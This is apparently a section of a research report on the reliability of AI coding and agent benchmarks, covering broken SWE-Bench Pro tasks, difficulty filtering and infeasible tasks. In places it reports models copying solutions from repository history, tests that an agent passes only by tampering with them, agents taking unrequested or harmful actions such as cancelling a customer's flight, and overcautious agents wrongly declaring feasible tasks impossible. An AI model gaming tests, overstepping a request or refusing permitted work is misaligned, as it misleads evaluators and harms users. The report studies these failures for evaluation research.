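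OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks that looked faulty. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents with access to the code ran the tests and investigated common failures several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks and formed an opinion before reading the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken (34.1% of the benchmark).

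OpenAI sorted the faults into four groups:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the solution that the request does not specify.
- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading prompts point toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.

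In the eight months before the audit, the best score on these 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. The higher score equals 587 tasks, which is more than the number of sound tasks in the benchmark.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Remaining tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Highest score without passing a broken task | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Fewest broken tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | 56 | 105 |

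These are minimums, because they assume that the model solved every one of the remaining tasks.

Low-coverage tests make a task easier, so they explain some of the passes, but they cannot explain all of them. The engineers most often chose low coverage as the main fault for about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark. Even if the model passed all of these and every sound task, it must also have passed about 36 tasks with some other fault, or about 26 by the agent-assisted review's count. On those tasks, the model must have guessed or already known what the tests required, unless the reviewers were too harsh and some of the tasks were fair.

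Leakage is a plausible source here as well. When OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February, it had found some memorized solutions, but the cases were fewer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Some models also found answers during the test itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models were copying solutions from the projects' version history.

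Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation holds for which task. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish task-by-task verdicts for either audit, so nobody else can recalculate scores with the broken tasks excluded. OpenAI did release all of the reviewers' labels from its 2024 review, and several later studies depend on them. Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset.

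### Audits that start from failures

OpenAI's first audit relied entirely on failed attempts at solving tasks to identify suspect ones, and its second audit relied on them in part. This works well for finding overly strict tests, because a correct solution that the tests reject is recorded as a failure, and reviewers see it when they read through the failures. But a weak test passes a wrong solution, so a review of failures misses the task.

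Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks. Ten of its 30 failures are correct solutions that strict tests rejected, and 14 of its 70 passes are wrong solutions that weak tests accepted, so it really solved 66 tasks. If reviewers audit only the failures and remove the ten faulty tasks, the score rises to 70 out of 90, or 78%. The benchmark now has fewer flawed tasks, but the score is 12 points above the 66% the agent really solved on the original set, up from 4 points before the audit.

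Reviews that don't start from failures tend to report more weak tests. Soon after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, an independent auditor used Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen tasks from it, and reported weak tests as a leading fault. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, requires letting people register with an invitation and no email address. The tests always supply an email address, so a program that still requires one would pass. Another task's tests were wrong. They had been written for a faulty "is not one of" operator that behaved exactly like "is one of", so an agent that followed the request correctly would fail. A single auditor working with a language model will make mistakes, but because the tasks were chosen at random, those with weak tests were as likely to be selected as those with strict ones.

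VentureBeat reports a similar exercise by Datacurve, a company that examined agents' attempts at SWE-Bench Pro and judged about a third of the pass or fail verdicts to be wrong. The errors included both correct attempts marked as failures and incorrect attempts marked as passes. The exact figure deserves some caution because a language model decided which attempts were correct, and Datacurve promotes its own benchmark, DeepSWE, as a more reliable alternative.

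Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, examined only solutions that had passed the original tests, taken from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. They wrote additional tests for these solutions. Some of the new tests run parts of the code that the original ones never reached. For others, the researchers generated plausible but incorrect solutions and looked for tests that would expose them. They strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks, and the stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the solutions that had previously passed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which put it in fifth place.

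A stronger test can also be unfair if it requires something the request left open. Part of the 16.6-point drop could therefore come from new tests that are too strict. Aggarwal and Hu raised scores by up to 12 points by loosening tests, and part of that gain came from accepting wrong solutions. The two studies used overlapping sets of leading agents on the same benchmark, and their changes moved scores by similar amounts in opposite directions. An audit that corrects only one kind of error cannot show whether the corrected score is more accurate than the original.

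Aggarwal and Hu observe that a single wrong solution that passes is enough to prove a test is weak. A solution that fails doesn't by itself prove that a test is too strict, because the solution may be wrong, and somebody has to compare it with an informally worded request to find out. This makes the findings of the more common kind of audit, which looks for overly strict tests, harder to confirm.

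An audit that starts from failures can also miss many faults of other kinds. Of the 500 tasks that Wang and colleagues read, 34 had not been solved by any of 131 agents. Fourteen of those 34 (41.2%) had a mismatch between ticket and pull request, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. An auditor who read only the 34 unsolved tasks would have missed 54 of the 68 mismatched tasks.

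The share of failed tasks that are flawed also grows as agents improve, even if the benchmark stays the same, because better agents solve the tasks that were only difficult. With Claude Opus 5 at 97%, an audit of its failures would cover 15 tasks and miss any weak tests that helped it pass the other 485.

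## Choosing tasks by how often models solve them

Benchmark makers sometimes run existing models on candidate tasks and drop those that the models always solve or that none of them solves, even when the tasks have working reference solutions, clear requests and fair tests. This filter deliberately selects tasks by how difficult they are for agents, while other filters do so only as a side effect.

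### Three rules and the reasons for them

Some benchmark makers drop tasks that models always solve. *OmniStepBench* takes its tasks from 22 older benchmarks. Its makers ran Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, three times on each single-step task and removed every task it solved all three times. Where an older benchmark labelled its tasks by difficulty, they kept only those marked medium or hard.

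Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a much less strict version of the rule in *HealthAgentBench*, which has 75 medical tasks in nine categories, such as finding tumor tissue in microscope images. They ran several agents on the candidate tasks and discarded a category only if every agent passed every task in it, so a single task that all the agents pass can stay. This removes little except trivial work. If a category had ten tasks and six agents each had a 95% chance of passing each task, the category would be discarded less than 5% of the time.

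Benchmark developers drop solved tasks because such tasks do not separate one model from another. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because every model in the latest generation had solved them in five out of five attempts. A similar concern motivated the harder tasks in version 3.0. On version 2.1, the scores of six leading agents ranged from 74.6% to 83.8%. Terminal-Bench reports that the same six ranged from 14.3% to 33.8% on version 3.0, so the gap between best and worst roughly doubled.

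Agents can also be compared by cost. In SWE-Serve, Williams and colleagues found four agents tied at a 64% pass rate, with average costs ranging from $0.95 to $7.24 per task. Even a task that every agent solves can therefore be useful for comparing them.

Benchmark makers may also drop tasks that no model solves. These tasks don't separate models either, and they are more likely than others to be broken. When building SWE-Serve, Williams and colleagues applied this rule to some of their candidates and rejected 13. They acknowledge that this did not show the 13 were invalid. They rejected another 28 because agents solved them too often, so solve rates explain 41 of the 103 rejections.

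A third approach keeps only tasks of medium difficulty. Ndzomga proposes running new agents only on tasks that earlier agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time. He wants to make testing cheaper, not to build new benchmarks, but the effect on the mix of tasks is the same. The rule comes from item response theory, a set of statistical methods for analyzing exams. In a simple version of the theory, the information that one attempt at a task gives about an agent's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 when p is 30% or 70%, and 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%. An attempt at a task that the agent solves half the time therefore gives nearly three times as much information as an attempt at one it solves 90% of the time.

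### What three trials do to a score

Suppose a model's success probability p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the candidate tasks, so that its expected score is 50%. The makers run it three times on each task and drop the tasks it solves every time. A task stays with probability 1 − p³, and on average three quarters of the tasks stay. The model's expected score on them in fresh runs is

∫p(1 − p³)dp ÷ ∫(1 − p³)dp = (1/2 − 1/5) ÷ (3/4) = 0.40,

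with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The selection identity from the start of the report gives the same answer. The model would score 80% on the quarter that the filter removed, so the error is 1/4 × (0.40 − 0.80), or minus 10 points.

A second model might also score 50% on all the candidates but have strengths unrelated to the first model's. For this model, the filter removes tasks at random, so its expected score stays at 50%, and two equally capable models now appear 10 points apart. A model with exactly the same strengths as the filtering model would also fall to 40%, and most real models would land somewhere between. The filter therefore penalizes the model used for filtering and, to a lesser degree, models with similar strengths.

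Dropping only the tasks that the model fails in all three trials has the opposite effect and raises its expected score from 50% to 60%. If the makers apply both rules, a task stays with probability

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p).

Half of the tasks stay, and the expected score remains at 50%, but the spread of success probabilities narrows. They now follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, a hump centered on 50%, and their variance falls from 1/12 to 1/20. Tasks that the model solves more than 90% of the time drop from 10% of the candidates to 2.8% of the benchmark, as do tasks that it solves less than 10% of the time.

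The filter leaves the average unchanged here only because this model started at 50%. Suppose a stronger model's success probabilities follow a Beta(4,1) distribution, which has a mean of 80%. The same filter turns this into Beta(5,2), with a mean of 71%. For a weak model with a Beta(1,4) distribution, the mean rises from 20% to 29%. Favoring tasks that a model solves about half the time pulls its score toward 50%, so the score no longer estimates how much of the original work the model can do.

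Researchers ran into these problems before agent benchmarks became common. Adversarial filtering makes language tests harder by removing the questions that a chosen model answers easily. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected that building tests to make current models fail guarantees low scores but obscures the abilities a benchmark should measure. Phang and colleagues (2021) found that the ranking of models on a filtered test could depend heavily on which model was used to filter it. The filter also favored questions on which human annotators disagreed, much as selecting agent tasks for low pass rates can favor those with unclear requests.

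*OmniStepBench* also reports how its filtering model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored when tested again on the tasks that remained. The model had solved each remaining single-step task in at most two of the three filter runs, or 67% of the time. In the later test, it scored 85.8% on the 20 text tasks and 55.0% on the 20 tasks with images. Partial credit, a difference in setup or luck in the filter runs may explain some of the high text score. A task that a model solves 90% of the time has a 27% chance of passing the filter, because one failure in three runs is enough to keep it. A filter applied to a mostly easy collection will therefore keep many easy tasks.

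The handicap is harder to see in these scores. Qwen3.6-27B, the next model in the family, scored 0.9 points lower than the filtering model on the text tasks and 20 points higher on the tasks with images. Each group has only 20 tasks, so a 20-point gap is a difference of four tasks.

### Rankings and scores from the middle tasks

Ndzomga tested the 30–70% rule on published results from eight benchmarks. He chose tasks using some agents' results, then checked whether other agents ranked in the same order on those tasks as on the full benchmark. The table shows the average rank correlation for the chosen tasks and for the same number of random tasks, where 1 means an identical order.

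| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Middle tasks | Random tasks, average | Random tasks, worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA | 82 of 165 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| τ-bench (airline) | 28 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 93 of 307 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 95 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
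| SWE-bench Verified (small version) | 21 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 15 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 4 of 65 | 0.74 | 0.36 | −0.19 |

Using only the middle tasks cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and reproduced the full benchmarks' rankings well, excluding SciCode, which has too few middle tasks for the rule to work. The middle tasks did much better than an average random draw on some benchmarks, but the difference was negligible on others, including Terminal-Bench, which had by far the most agents. The main benefit is protection from an unlucky draw. Some of the agreement with the full rankings is automatic, because the middle tasks are part of the full benchmark.

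Keeping only the hardest tasks worked worst, with an average correlation of 0.64. When nearly every agent fails nearly every task, a few lucky passes decide the ranking. Benchmark makers who keep only tasks that current models can't solve leave room for later models to improve, but their benchmarks may rank current models inaccurately at release.

The set of tasks in the middle band also changes as agents improve. Agents begin to solve tasks in the band almost every time, and tasks they used to fail enter it. Ndzomga therefore recommends occasionally running the full benchmark, especially after a large jump in ability. He also advises against reporting raw scores from the reduced set.

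Good evidence supports that last piece of advice. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) adapted the rule to estimate scores. For each agent, they selected the 20% of a benchmark's tasks on which the other agents' success rate was closest to 50%. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent's score on these 100 tasks differed from its full score by a median of 12.6 points, compared with 3.3 points for 100 random tasks. The adapted rule did worse than random selection on eight of ten benchmarks.

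The errors also ran in the direction that the arithmetic predicts. On SWE-bench Verified, the median agent solved about 73% of all tasks but about 60% of the selected ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, the median agent solved 27% of all tasks but about 48% of the selected ones. The selected tasks alone would therefore make the two benchmarks seem much closer in difficulty for agents than they are.

Benchmark makers can also select for difficulty without running any agents, as OpenAI did when it favored long tasks for SWE-bench Verified. This also distorts scores. Asgari and colleagues had a language model rate several aspects of each task's difficulty from its description, then kept the 20% of tasks with the highest combined ratings. On SWE-bench Verified, agents' scores on these tasks differed from their scores on the full benchmark by a median of 25.8 points.

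### Easy tasks with costly failures

Suppose an agent handles refund requests correctly 99% of the time and pays the wrong customer in the other 1%. A filter that drops tasks the agent solves in three out of three trials would remove this task about 97% of the time. But a company that used the agent for 100,000 refunds a year would pay the wrong customer about 1,000 times.

A better agent might make this mistake one time in 1,000, which would save the company from 900 wrong payments. But p(1 − p) ranks refunds among the least informative tasks, and a benchmark of middle tasks would not show the improvement. The formula measures how well a task separates agents per attempt. It does not measure how often people need the work done or how serious a failure would be.

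Keeping an easy task in the benchmark would not be enough to reveal rare failures. If a model fails a task 1% of the time, three attempts would show no failures 97% of the time, and an evaluator would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Needing that many attempts is a fair reason to leave easy tasks out of a general benchmark, but a poor reason to treat them as solved.

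### The hardest tasks and the broken ones

A rule that drops every unsolved task removes very hard tasks along with impossible ones. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) audited 125 unsolved Terminal-Bench 3 tasks, as described earlier. Such a rule would have removed all of them, including the 78 that passed the audit's checks.

If Williams and colleagues had applied their early rule to every SWE-Serve candidate, they would have removed the nine admitted tasks that were still unsolved at review, four of which agents later solved. The 13 candidates that the rule did remove may have included similar tasks. Sound tasks that no current model can solve are also the most likely to show how the next generation of models has improved.

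### Why reviewers rejected 555 Terminal-Bench 3 submissions

The reviewers of Terminal-Bench 3 closed 555 pull requests without merging them, about half of the 1,081 in its production record. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues used a language model to classify each closed submission by its main reason for rejection, based on the review threads. The most common reason was that the task was too easy. Other submissions had unclear requests, faulty tests or unreliable environments, were duplicates, or were closed for procedural reasons. The table shows how often agents passed the rejected tasks, excluding runs in which the researchers had told them to cheat.

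| Main reason for rejection | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Insufficient difficulty | 64% |
| Poor quality or faulty metadata | 45% |
| Tests that an agent could trick | 41% |
| Broken or unpredictable setup | 18% |
| Ambiguous or underspecified request | 17% |
| Tests tied to one solution, or task too hard | 10% |

Agents failed more than a third of their attempts at the tasks that reviewers considered too easy. These tasks did not reach the benchmark, although a company considering an agent for such work would want to know that failure rate. The best agent scored 34% when version 3.0 launched. But reviewers had chosen the tasks partly because agents struggled with them, so the score is weak evidence of how often agents fail at terminal work in general.

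A low pass rate does not show why agents fail a task. Tasks with an ambiguous request and tasks with a broken setup had almost the same average pass rate, and a sound but difficult task could easily have the same rate. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found that agents had attempted 349 of the rejected submissions. The agents passed more than half of their attempts on about 31% of these, and at most a fifth of their attempts on about 42%. Reviewers therefore rejected more tasks that agents mostly failed than tasks that agents mostly passed, even though insufficient difficulty was the most common reason for rejection.

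The labels are rough, because the language model read each thread once and could give only one reason even when a task had several faults. The pass rates, however, come from the agents' runs and do not depend on the labels. If the makers had accepted every submission with a low pass rate, they would have let in many tasks that reviewers found faulty.

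## Tasks where the right response is to stop, refuse or change nothing

All the filters described so far test in some way whether a task can be solved. An infeasible task, one that nobody can properly complete as stated, fails them all. It has no reference solution to run, and every agent's solve rate on it is zero. Other tasks need no work, such as a report of a bug that somebody has already fixed. Since 2023, several research groups have deliberately put such tasks into benchmarks. In most of their experiments, agents often carried on when they should have stopped.

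### The row that solvable tasks leave out

A request is either feasible or infeasible, and an agent either attempts it or abstains.

| | Agent attempts the task | Agent abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible task | Success or a failed attempt | Wrongful abstention |
| Infeasible task | False continuation | Correct abstention |

If a benchmark contains only solvable tasks, an agent can pass a task only by attempting it, so it loses nothing by attempting every one. An agent that can tell when to stop gets no credit for that ability, and it loses a point whenever it stops by mistake.

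Suppose agent A solves 80% of feasible tasks and stops on 30% of infeasible ones, while agent B manages 75% on both. If q is the share of requests that are infeasible, the shares they handle correctly are

A: 0.80(1 − q) + 0.30q = 0.80 − 0.50q

B: 0.75(1 − q) + 0.75q = 0.75.

The two agents tie when q is 10%, and B is better above that. On a benchmark of only solvable tasks, A would lead by five points. At the company described earlier, where 200 of 1,000 requests are infeasible, B would lead 75% to 70%.

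This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If continuing with an infeasible task does c times as much harm as failing a feasible one, the agents tie when 0.05(1 − q) = 0.45cq, where q is the share of requests that are infeasible. If c is 5, B becomes the better choice once about 2% of requests are infeasible.

### Impossible requests in WebArena and OSWorld

WebArena, the benchmark of copied websites, has included a few impossible requests since its release in 2023. One is for the contact number of an online shop whose site doesn't list it, and the agent should reply that the information is not available. The published success rates imply that 36 of the 812 tasks are of this kind.

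Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without an instruction to stop if it believed a task was impossible.

| GPT-4's instructions | Success on feasible tasks | Success on infeasible tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told that it may stop | 8.6% | 77.8% | 11.7% |
| Not told | 13.0% | 44.4% | 14.4% |

With the instruction, GPT-4 wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Removing the instruction raised the overall score, but only because so few of the tasks are infeasible. By the same arithmetic as for agents A and B, GPT-4 would have scored higher with the instruction if more than about 12% of the tasks had been infeasible. These scores are long out of date.

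*VisualWebArena* (2024), a follow-up that adds tasks with images, made 46 of its 910 tasks impossible. An agent must explain why the task is impossible, and a language model checks the explanation, so an agent can't pass by giving up without looking.

OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, has 30 infeasible tasks among its 369 and scores them by a simpler rule. According to *AnyAct* (2026), an agent scores one on each of these tasks if its final action is to declare failure, and zero otherwise. An agent that declared failure immediately on every task would therefore score 8% overall, and 38% on the tasks for the image editor GIMP, where 10 of 26 are infeasible. An agent that never declares failure can score at most 92% overall.

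Some agent software includes instructions for reporting a task as impossible. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OSWorld mention contradictory or impossible requirements and give the exact marker for reporting them. The results therefore reflect how well the model spots impossible requests after being warned that there may be some.

Other researchers drop infeasible tasks when they reuse the benchmarks. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) bases its main evaluation on 581 WebArena tasks with feasible objectives. *OS-MAP* (2025) removed OSWorld's infeasible tasks because their descriptions were ambiguous or their solutions were indirect and hard to grade. One removed task was to convert a PowerPoint presentation to video and play it in the media player VLC.

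The objection in *OS-MAP* has some merit, because proving that a task is infeasible means ruling out every possible solution, while one working solution is enough to prove it feasible. Somebody who labels the PowerPoint request impossible may have missed a way to do it. Later studies have therefore mostly built infeasible tasks so that an overlooked solution is unlikely.

### How an agent passed by doing nothing

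The do-nothing agent described earlier passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks because those tasks are intentionally impossible. Zhu and colleagues found that the verifier counts an unchanged environment as success on these tasks. An agent that refuses to change a ticket after reading the fare rules leaves the database in the same state as an agent that never starts. In the retail section, where 6% of tasks are impossible, the do-nothing agent scores far lower. WebArena had a similar fault. Its language-model judge accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "not available".

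One remedy is to require the agent to explain why a task can't be done, as VisualWebArena does. Another is to pair each infeasible task with a feasible one that differs in one detail, and to give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. For example, a request to change a ticket that can't be changed would be paired with the same request for a ticket that can. An agent that does nothing would pass the first task but fail the second, so it would get no credit.

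*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 such pairs in 42 simulated environments. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the request and acts with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. For tasks that change something, the verifier checks that the agent did not take the critical action, and a language model judges whether its final reply refuses or asks for clarification, so stopping silently does not count.

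Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, handling 59.5% of pairs correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the feasible tasks and abstained correctly on 59.1% of their twins.

Pairing makes half the tasks infeasible, which is unlikely to match any real workload. To predict performance at work, an evaluator needs the rate of correct action on feasible tasks, the rate of correct abstention on infeasible ones, and an estimate of the share of real requests that are infeasible. Gemini 3 Flash acted correctly on 91.7% of feasible tasks and abstained correctly on 43.6% of infeasible ones. For Opus 4.7, the rates were 76.5% and 79.0%. Gemini 3 Flash leads by 15 points on feasible tasks, but Opus 4.7 would handle more requests correctly if over 30% were infeasible.

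In one task, a customer wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which could leave a real customer with no ticket. In tasks where the problem appears only partway through, 74% of the failures to abstain came after the agent had seen the problem in a tool's output. The models did best when a necessary tool was missing (67% of pairs) and worst when sources conflicted (28%).

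Language models wrote the tasks and the environments. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them as well designed, so faulty tasks are unlikely to explain most of the failures. Each model attempted each task once, so a gap of a few points between two models may be due to chance.

### Bugs that somebody has already fixed

A software team's ticket list includes reports of bugs that no longer exist, perhaps because a developer fixed them while working on something else. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle such reports. They built their benchmark, FixedBench, from 200 random SWE-bench Verified tasks and applied the reference solution to each before the agent started. An agent could add tests or comments, but any change to the working code counted as a failure.

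The five models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases when they received only the original issue as instructions. They also had a working setup for running the code and the project's full history, in which the latest change was the fix. The researchers then tried different instructions on two of the models. The table shows how often each model left the working code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
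|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it, or report that it is gone and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The agents did much better only when the instruction both told them to check for the bug first and allowed them to change nothing. A review of Sonnet 4.6's actions suggests why. It recognized that the bug was already fixed about as often under the third instruction (79.5%) as under the fourth (81.0%), but under the third it more often edited the code anyway. More reasoning hardly helped. GPT-5.4 mini's rate of correct abstention rose from 61.5% at the lowest effort setting to 65.8% at the highest, a difference within the margin of error.

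Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from training, since most of the tasks used to train coding agents require a change. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it is plausible because training on solvable tasks rewards an agent for attempting every task, as a benchmark of solvable tasks does.

The fourth instruction did not reduce success on ordinary, unfixed bugs, but it made the models more likely to leave the code unchanged when a bug was only partly fixed. For 150 tasks, the researchers applied a faulty fix by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, so the code still needed work. Given only the issue, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the fourth instruction, the rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

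The faulty fixes seem to have misled the agents. Sonnet 4.6 solved 8.7% of these tasks when given only the issue and code containing a faulty fix, compared with 27.3% when it started from the original, unfixed code. Even the higher figure is low because the weaker model had already failed all of these tasks, which excluded the easy ones. Still, a company that adopted the fourth instruction because of the first experiment might not notice that its agents had begun to dismiss bugs that hadn't been fixed.

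FixedBench may count some reasonable edits as failures. Wang and colleagues judged 30 of the 500 original fixes in SWE-bench Verified defective. At that rate, about 12 of FixedBench's 200 fixes would be defective, and an agent might be right to change them. That could account for about 6 percentage points of the 35% to 65%. In 87% of the cases where Sonnet 4.6 made unnecessary edits, it changed something other than the reported problem, often a similar one. A maintainer might welcome some of these unrequested changes.

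### Taking away an essential tool

FeasiGen, a method from May 2026, makes tasks infeasible by removing tools. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) started with 2,327 tasks from four benchmarks, including τ-bench, in which an agent can use only a fixed list of tools. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each attempted every task. The researchers treated a tool as essential if it appeared in every successful attempt at a task, then removed the essential tools. A request to make a payment, for instance, becomes infeasible without the payment tool, even if the agent can still look up the customer's account.

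This produced 1,036 infeasible tasks. A tool that all three models use may still have a substitute, so two people checked a sample of 283 tasks. They judged 94.7% to be truly infeasible. In about half of the 15 exceptions, another tool could do the same job. For example, one task no longer included a dictionary, but the agent could still use a search engine.

Nine models then attempted the infeasible tasks. Their average rates of false continuation ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. These averages give the four source benchmarks equal weight, although τ-bench supplied only 107 of the tasks and was the hardest for most models. If every task counts equally, the range is 21.5% to 65.4%. Continuing also wasted computing power. When models carried on and failed, they used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) as when they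 stopped early.

FeasiGen's instructions made stopping easier than it often is at work. They told each model to check whether the task was possible, to reply "STOP" with a reason if a tool was missing, and not to try workarounds. In FixedBench, instructions that allowed the agent to change nothing raised correct abstention by 15.5 and 28 points. Agents without such instructions might continue more often than the FeasiGen results suggest.

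Cheng and colleagues report that they kept only tasks that all three reference models completed using the same essential tools. This rule favors tasks that are easy for current models and have one obvious solution. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's report that GPT-5.5 completed only 19.4% of the 165 original τ-bench tasks, or about 32, since 107 tasks passed the filter. The runs used to build the benchmark may have had different settings or a looser definition of success. In the human check, 28 of the 30 sampled τ-bench tasks were confirmed, which offers some reassurance.

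The paper also counts the infeasible tasks that each model "correctly completed", and suggests that the models may have memorized the answers. For all nine models, this count equals the number of false continuations. Either every false continuation ended in a correct answer, which would cast doubt on whether the tasks were infeasible, or the counts include wrong answers too. In 91 of 100 such cases checked by hand, the model answered without using any of the required tools. That is consistent with memorization, but the counts don't show how common memorization was.

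False continuation fell sharply when one model planned the work and another carried it out. The best pair continued on only 2.6% of the infeasible tasks, perhaps because planning makes a missing tool obvious before work begins. But the researchers tested these pairs only on infeasible tasks. A planner that rejected every request would have scored 0%, so the result doesn't show whether the pairs could tell infeasible tasks from feasible ones.

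### Goals that no plan can reach

Formal planning puzzles allow a stronger guarantee that a task is unsolvable. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. A hidden set of rules determines which actions are legal and whether any sequence of them reaches the goal. The researchers made ten of the tasks unsolvable with small changes, such as removing the only truck in the destination city.

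Four models made 360 attempts at the unsolvable tasks, using nine methods. They recognized that the goal was impossible in 32 of these attempts (8.9%), even though the instructions explained how to declare a task unsolvable. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, they wrongly declared the goal impossible once.

The 32 successes also overstate how broadly the models could recognize impossible goals. Of the 22 achieved when models had to write a complete plan in advance, 13 were on one task, in which a robot can never pick anything up. But the study tested only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. The researchers deliberately excluded models trained to reason at length, which may do better. The study is good evidence that a model can be able to plan and still fail to recognize impossible goals, but weak evidence of how often current agents fail this way.

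ImpossibleBench applies a similar idea to code, using tasks whose tests contradict the written request. An agent can pass only by departing from the request or tampering with the tests, so a pass counts against it. The agent should instead report the contradiction. This design can identify agents that treat passing the tests as the goal, which ordinary benchmarks can't do when their tests and requests agree.

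### Noticing a problem without acting on it

FixedBench found that an agent can recognize that a bug is gone and edit the code anyway. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) directly measured this gap between what an agent recognizes and what it does. The study used blocked versions of feasible tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from the retail section of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In one, the agent has to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. Some versions lack something the task needs, others have unclear or conflicting requirements, and a third kind, called traps, looks normal until the agent starts work.

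To get full credit on a blocked task, the agent has to identify the real problem, avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task and give the correct reason. GPT-5.5 identified the problem in 54 of 64 blocked Terminal-Bench tasks but got full credit in only 26. Some of the credit it lost in the 28 tasks where it identified the problem but fell short came from rules about how to report it, so GPT-5.5 didn't necessarily ignore the problem each time. A test of only whether GPT-5.5 could tell that a task was impossible would have missed most of the tasks where it lost credit.

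The agent itself also has to make the decision to stop, refuse or change nothing. In one test, the software around the model wrote the report abandoning the task, based on the state of the environment. A simple check gave credit for 53 of the 64 tasks, although the model had written none of those reports.

Chen and colleagues then searched for better versions of the software around the model, including its instructions and stopping rules, without retraining the model. On Terminal-Bench, a search that considered only blocked tasks raised the full-credit rate on the tasks used in the search from 45.3% to 93.8%. The same kind of search on the retail tasks produced a version that got 8 of 32 new blocked tasks right, no better than the original, and completed 9 of 32 new feasible tasks, down from 19.

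A second search also rewarded completing feasible tasks. Its retail version got 10 of the new blocked tasks right and completed 19 of the feasible ones. The difference between 8 and 10 blocked tasks could easily be chance, since the agent attempted each task once. The drop in completed feasible tasks under the first search is much larger, and a test without feasible tasks would not have shown it.

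Traps were the hardest kind of blocked task. The agent never properly abandoned any of the 11 new retail traps, whichever version of the software it used. Other studies may overstate how well agents abstain if the problem in their tasks is visible from the start. However, Liu and colleagues found no consistent difference between problems visible at the start and those that appeared later. The two studies disagree about whether late problems are harder, but they used different tasks and scoring rules, and both found failures of each kind.

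### Infeasible tasks made from feasible ones

Most of the infeasible tasks in these studies are altered versions of tasks that somebody could solve. FixedBench needs a known fix to apply, and FeasiGen needs successful attempts from which to identify the essential tools. A paired benchmark needs a feasible version of each infeasible task. A request with no solvable version cannot enter any of them, so the original requirement that tasks have a solution still affects which infeasible tasks researchers can study.

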